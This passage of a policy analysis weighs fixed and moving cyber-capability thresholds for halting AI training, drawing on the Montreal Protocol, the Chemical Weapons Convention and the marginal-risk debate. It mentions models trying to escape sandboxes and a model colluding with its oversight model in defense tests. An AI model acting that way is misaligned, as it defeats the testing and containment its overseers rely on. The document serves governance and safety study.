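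The most specific result was the two presidents' agreement, as Bessent described it, that people should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. The agreement limits how armies use AI but not how capable a model may become, and "major" is as open to interpretation as "hardened". A cyberattack that shut down a hospital might not count as a major military operation, particularly if criminals carried it out.

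As of late November, neither government had announced an absolute or defense-relative cyber threshold, or a commitment to halt training. In July, more than 1,000 AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, according to CBS News. The dialogue could contribute to that work if the exchange of testing methods goes ahead. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

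## Formulations that combine a fixed bar with a moving one

Rival governments could agree on a fixed list of targets more easily than on a panel's judgment, but the list goes out of date. Mixed designs keep part of the rule fixed and let another part change as defenses change.

### A target list renewed on a schedule

Re-baselining means replacing a baseline with a newer one by a set procedure. In the simplest version, the Test Center from the absolute clause would rebuild its 50 systems every January with that month's software and patches. Training would still halt when a model took control of 25 of them, and the developer could have a halted model tested again on the rebuilt systems.

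This rule deals well with repaired flaws. Suppose a model breaks 27 of the systems on the 2027 list, so its developer has to stop training. Maintainers then fix most of the flaws it used, and it breaks only 12 of the systems on the 2028 list. Training resumes without anyone having to argue that the old list was obsolete.

A defense-relative threshold can miss a growing danger to older systems when attack and defense improve at the same pace. If the best model breaks 24 of the 50 systems on a new list every January, it never triggers a halt, even though each list is harder than the last. By 2031 the best model might be able to break all 50 systems on the 2027 list, which would endanger any hospital still running 2027 software.

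Governments repeatedly revised two older rules, in opposite directions. One was a US rule from the 1990s that required licenses to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, partly because weapons designers could use them. The limit for military buyers there rose from 2,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 190,000 million by 2002, a 95-fold increase. Each increase was reasonable because ordinary computers kept getting faster, and a government can't easily control something that shops sell all over the world. But the calculations needed to design a weapon had not become any harder.

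The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, first required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Experts review the science at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the limits for chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries present and voting. Adjustments bind every party without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

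A cyber agreement could copy this division. Experts would update the software on the list by a quick procedure, while governments would have to approve any change to the score of 25. The voting rule would be less useful to the United States and China, since neither can be outvoted in a two-country agreement. The ozone treaty also had a steadier reference point, because a molecule of a given chemical does the same damage however many others are in use, whereas a list of current software changes with the market, as the computer limits did.

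The closest current proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is for industry-wide limits on AI capabilities in general. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as writing that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures rises and human capabilities grow. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI, each new model would help raise the limit on the next one.

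### A reference defender

A reference defender is a fully specified defense that serves as the opponent in a test. The agreement would publish its software, settings, AI model and response rules. For example, the defender's AI might have to read every alert within a minute and disconnect any machine that tries to copy the password database. Training would halt if a new model defeated this defense in at least 75% of runs. A new edition of the defense would come out every January.

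Fixing the defender settles whose defenses count. Governments don't have to reveal anything about their own hospitals, so they have no reason to misstate how well those hospitals can withstand an attack. Unlike the Zero Energy test, this one also includes a response to the attack. A model that breaks into networks easily but sets off alarms at every step would take over an unmonitored network but fail against the reference defender. That is the right result if most operators respond as quickly as the reference defender does.

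Many real defenders are weaker than the reference defender. If the reference defender has a 40% chance of catching an intruder at each of six steps, as in the earlier hospital example, the intruder succeeds only 5% of the time. At a hospital whose overworked staff have only a 4% chance at each step, the intruder succeeds 78% of the time. The test would clear a model that could defeat that hospital in most attempts. Drafters could slow the reference defender down to match a typical hospital, but they would then have to argue again about which hospital is typical.

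The defender's AI could be the model under test or its predecessor. If both sides use the new model, the score may stay near 50% no matter how capable the model becomes, as the objection about equal access predicts. A model playing both sides might also cooperate with itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "colluding with oversight models" among the behaviors the company studies.

A test that pits a new model against its predecessor on defense covers theft and attacks before release, but it gives developers an incentive to take small steps. Suppose the attacker wins 50% of runs when the two models are equally good, and ten percentage points more for each step the attacking model is ahead. A developer that advances three steps in one release scores 80% and has to stop, but one that makes the same progress over three releases scores 60% each time and never has to.

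Naming one defender model for the whole year largely fixes this, since the third release then faces the same defender as the first and scores 80%. The halt should depend on the score against this older defender, because operators don't yet have anything better. Evaluators should still run the second test, which gives the defender the new model, to find out whether early access would help. If the attacker's success falls from 80% to 30%, early access for defenders could remove much of the danger, but if it stays at 80%, early access alone will do little.

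Both governments would need to be able to run and inspect the defender's AI, which favors a model with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Such a model would probably be weaker than the best commercial one, so the threshold would trigger earlier.

OpenAI already does something similar to test its own containment. It said in November that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its sandboxes, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The defense is a real system that OpenAI can specify completely, and the attackers improve with each model. But OpenAI uses the results to check its own security, and it hasn't published the defense for others to test against.

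### A fixed trigger with a relative release condition

A halt could start at an absolute threshold and end when defenses have improved by a stated amount. For example, training would stop when a model took control of 25 of the 50 frozen systems. The developer would then give the model to the people who maintain and operate those systems. Training would resume once the same model could take control of no more than five of the current copies.

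This design suits software like Firefox, whose developers can fix hundreds of flaws in a month, so a halt might last weeks. It suits volunteer-run projects much less well. If the release condition covered the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, training could stay halted for almost four years while volunteers who never signed the agreement fixed them. The AI developer would at least have a strong reason to pay for their help.

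OpenAI's release conditions mostly concern what happens inside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls that applied to Astra in August, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff couldn't continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

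One of OpenAI's rules depends partly on outside defenses. In November OpenAI wrote that it trains frontier models without live internet access because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and "the security of internet infrastructure". By that reasoning, better-protected infrastructure could help justify relaxing the rule, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much better the protection would have to be. A News reports that Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before they cross each capability threshold. Agreeing in advance would help here too, because a developer whose model is already halted has an incentive to argue for an easier condition.

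The idea of using a delay to improve defenses is older. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. They urged governments and others to also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. This period exists because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it, even as the most advanced models cost more and more to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a powerful gaming chip a couple of years later. For cybersecurity, she suggests training critical infrastructure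 operators, building new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack.

Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities somewhat and by forecasting them earlier. She does not propose halting training. A halt adds less to the buffer than it might seem to, because it stops the next model but doesn't by itself keep the current one from attackers. If a rival matched the halted model after six months and the defensive work took nine, attackers could have three months with a model that defenders weren't ready for. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes widely available models better at hacking.

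### How much a head start helps

The race model can show what early access is worth. Suppose defenders get a new model *h* months before attackers, and attackers find nothing during that time. If *h* is at least as long as the patch time *p*, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw before the fix is in place becomes:

*P* = [*a*/(*a* + *d*)] · exp(−*d*·(*h* − *p*))

As before, attackers find the flaw at a rate of *a* = 1 per month, defenders at *d* = 3, and patching takes one month. With a two-month head start, any flaw that defenders find in the first month is fixed before attackers begin. Defenders have only a 5% chance of missing it in that month, and if they do, attackers have a 25% chance of finding it before it is patched. The head start reduces attackers' overall chance of doing so from 72% to about 1%.

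This result depends heavily on patch time. If a hospital takes three months to install fixes, a two-month head start reduces the attacker's chance only from 96% to 72%. The attacker would have the same chance against an operator that takes one month to install fixes and has no head start.

The assumption that attackers find nothing during the head start is also too optimistic. They keep their old tools and can buy older models, so they continue searching, but more slowly.

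| Attackers' search rate during the two months | Attacker finds the flaw before the fix |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 per month, the rate before AI | 13% |
| 0.5 per month, half the rate with the new model | 48% |
| 1 per month, the same as with the new model | 72% |

If the models attackers already have are half as fast as the new one, the head start removes only about a third of the danger. It removes much more when the new model is far ahead of everything attackers can get. The first patches add to the danger by showing attackers where to look, and developers keep adding code that nobody has searched yet.

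Widening access helps more defenders but makes a leak more likely. Suppose 200 organizations have early access, roughly the number in Anthropic's expanded Project Glasswing, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use the model. The chance of at least one leak in two months is about 33%. A developer could reduce this risk by giving access only to companies that make widely used software, but a hospital would then have to rely on those companies to fix its specialized programs.

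OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) announced a trusted access program that would give qualifying defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities. It also described Aardvark, an AI agent that scans code for flaws and proposes patches, and promised free coverage for selected noncommercial open-source projects. Neither measure was a condition for resuming training. An agreement that made them a condition would have to count completed repairs rather than access granted, because a defender who receives access may not have the staff to use it.

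The agreement also needs a second, higher threshold, because the model still breaks 25 of the frozen systems after defenders finish their work, and the original trigger would immediately stop training again. The next halt could begin at 40 of the frozen systems, for example. The agreement must also specify the defensive work that would end that halt.

### A general standard backed by a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad definition of chemical weapons with three lists of chemicals. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The lists, called schedules, name chemicals that governments have to declare and inspectors may check. They determine only how closely inspectors watch a chemical,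 so using chlorine to kill people violates the Convention even though chlorine isn't on any of them.

This arrangement works well for new weapons. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't listed in the schedules. The general criterion already prohibited it, and the parties added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year.

A cyber version might prohibit training any model that could shut down essential services faster than operators could restore them. It would also list specific tests, and training would halt automatically if a model reached the stated score on any of them. The general standard would cover dangers that the tests missed. For example, a model might phone hospital help desks and persuade staff to reset passwords, without hacking any software.

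A model that falls just below every score on the list is a hard case. One government could insist that it violates the general standard and the other could deny it, much as they might dispute a Review Panel's finding. The Convention lets a government demand a short-notice inspection in another member country, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments might be just as reluctant to use a general standard against a powerful rival's training run.

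The chemical criterion also relies on purpose and quantity, which are less useful for judging an AI model. A ton of nerve agent has no plausible peaceful use, but a model that finds flaws for Mozilla can find the same flaws for a criminal, and one copy is enough to do both. The cyber standard therefore has to be based on effects, which depend on how well operators can defend themselves.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure but gives its general standard less force. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cybersecurity is one of three categories that meet all five criteria, and each has a High and a Critical level. A danger outside those categories doesn't trigger a halt, however serious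 it is. OpenAI can also remove categories, as it did in 2025 when it moved persuasion out of the framework to handle it through other policies. Under the Convention, by contrast, a chemical removed from the schedules would still be banned as a weapon.

### Whether renewal can raise the bar forever

Ratcheting happens when each renewal raises the threshold and none lowers it. All four designs allow this to some extent.

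| Design | What raises the bar | What could limit the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed target list | Each list has better-protected software | A second limit measured on the original list |
| Reference defender | Each edition has a better AI model | A second test against the first edition |
| Fixed trigger, relative release | Each completed halt leads to a higher trigger | Agreeing on the whole series of triggers, and the work each one requires, before the first halt |
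| General standard with a list | The parties drop or weaken tests that many models can pass | Keeping the general standard in force when a test leaves the list |

The renewed list and the reference defender are the most exposed to the ratchet, because their bar rises every January even if nobody decides to raise it. The relative release condition controls the ratchet best of the four, because its bar rises only after defenders have repaired something. Governments could still choose an easy series of conditions, though.

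A limit based on the original list would eventually halt training over obsolete software, the problem renewal is meant to solve. As a reasonable compromise, the old list could trigger a review instead of an automatic halt. If a model in 2031 broke all 50 of the 2027 systems, inspectors would check how many hospitals and utilities still used that software before deciding whether to halt training.

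A bar can also move when a developer describes it differently. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, only the Critical cyber level mentions zero-days. Eight months later, OpenAI described the High level as covering working remote zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". Critical still requires more, because the model must find such flaws in many critical systems without human help. OpenAI may only have been clarifying what High always meant, but an agreement should treat a new description as an amendment. Otherwise, a developer could raise the bar without anyone's approval.

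### The debate on marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes models that other developers have already released, the bar can keep rising even if its wording never changes. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly referred to this kind of comparison.

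The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that if an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, attackers will use that one, and stricter safeguards will burden a developer without making anyone much safer. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in such a case, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the other developer. In its May 2025 policy, since replaced, Anthropic made a similar argument and promised to press the US government for regulation. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

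They doubt that companies can meet these conditions. A developer rarely knows exactly how capable a rival's model is or which safeguards protect it. Attackers may not know which model is the least protected, may find it hard to switch, or may combine two models that are good at different things. In each of these cases, a second poorly protected model adds danger. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival also sets no lower limit, because OpenAI can follow the rival down each time and remain slightly above it.

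Williams and colleagues also worry, as Jackson and colleagues do, that small increases can add up. They call this a "boiling frog" effect. Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise expected damage by up to 10% over the models already released. After 24 models, expected damage could be almost ten times as high, even though every model complied. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers specify which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

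The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by moving at the same speed in smaller steps. It also argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk must be large. In a commenter's counterexample, three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 90% chance of failing to control it. The third developer raises the total risk only from 86.4% to 89.3%. The post's author accepted that the original arithmetic was too simple but replied that it is more accurate when the risks are small. That is right for most cyber risks. If three developers each independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third would add almost a full percentage point to a total of about 3%.

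Some wording would prevent later developers from ever triggering a halt. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's 2025 framework, under which a model reached the critical level only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet that test, because an attacker could use the other one. Meta's second framework avoids this by comparing a model with what people could do without general-purpose AI. OpenAI similarly requires a tracked risk to be new compared with the harm people could already do without frontier AI, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example.

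The industry's common position can be read as setting either a fixed or a moving bar. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If existing tools include AI models released a month earlier, a long series of small improvements could fall entirely outside the frameworks.

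The LessWrong post mentions another option, a limit on how fast a developer may increase marginal risk, though its author hadn't seen anyone propose one. If each developer had its own limit, ten developers could add ten times as much risk as one, so a single limit would have to cover them all. Even then, an increase of 20% a year would double the risk in just under four years. The limit would give defenders more time at each level of risk, but the agreement would still need a fixed ceiling.

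The case for using marginal risk assumes that one developer stops while its rivals continue, so it is weaker when governments halt training together. Developers in countries outside the agreement could still catch up, and models already public would stay public. But even if a public model matches the halted one, the halt still prevents the training of a successor more capable than any model yet released.
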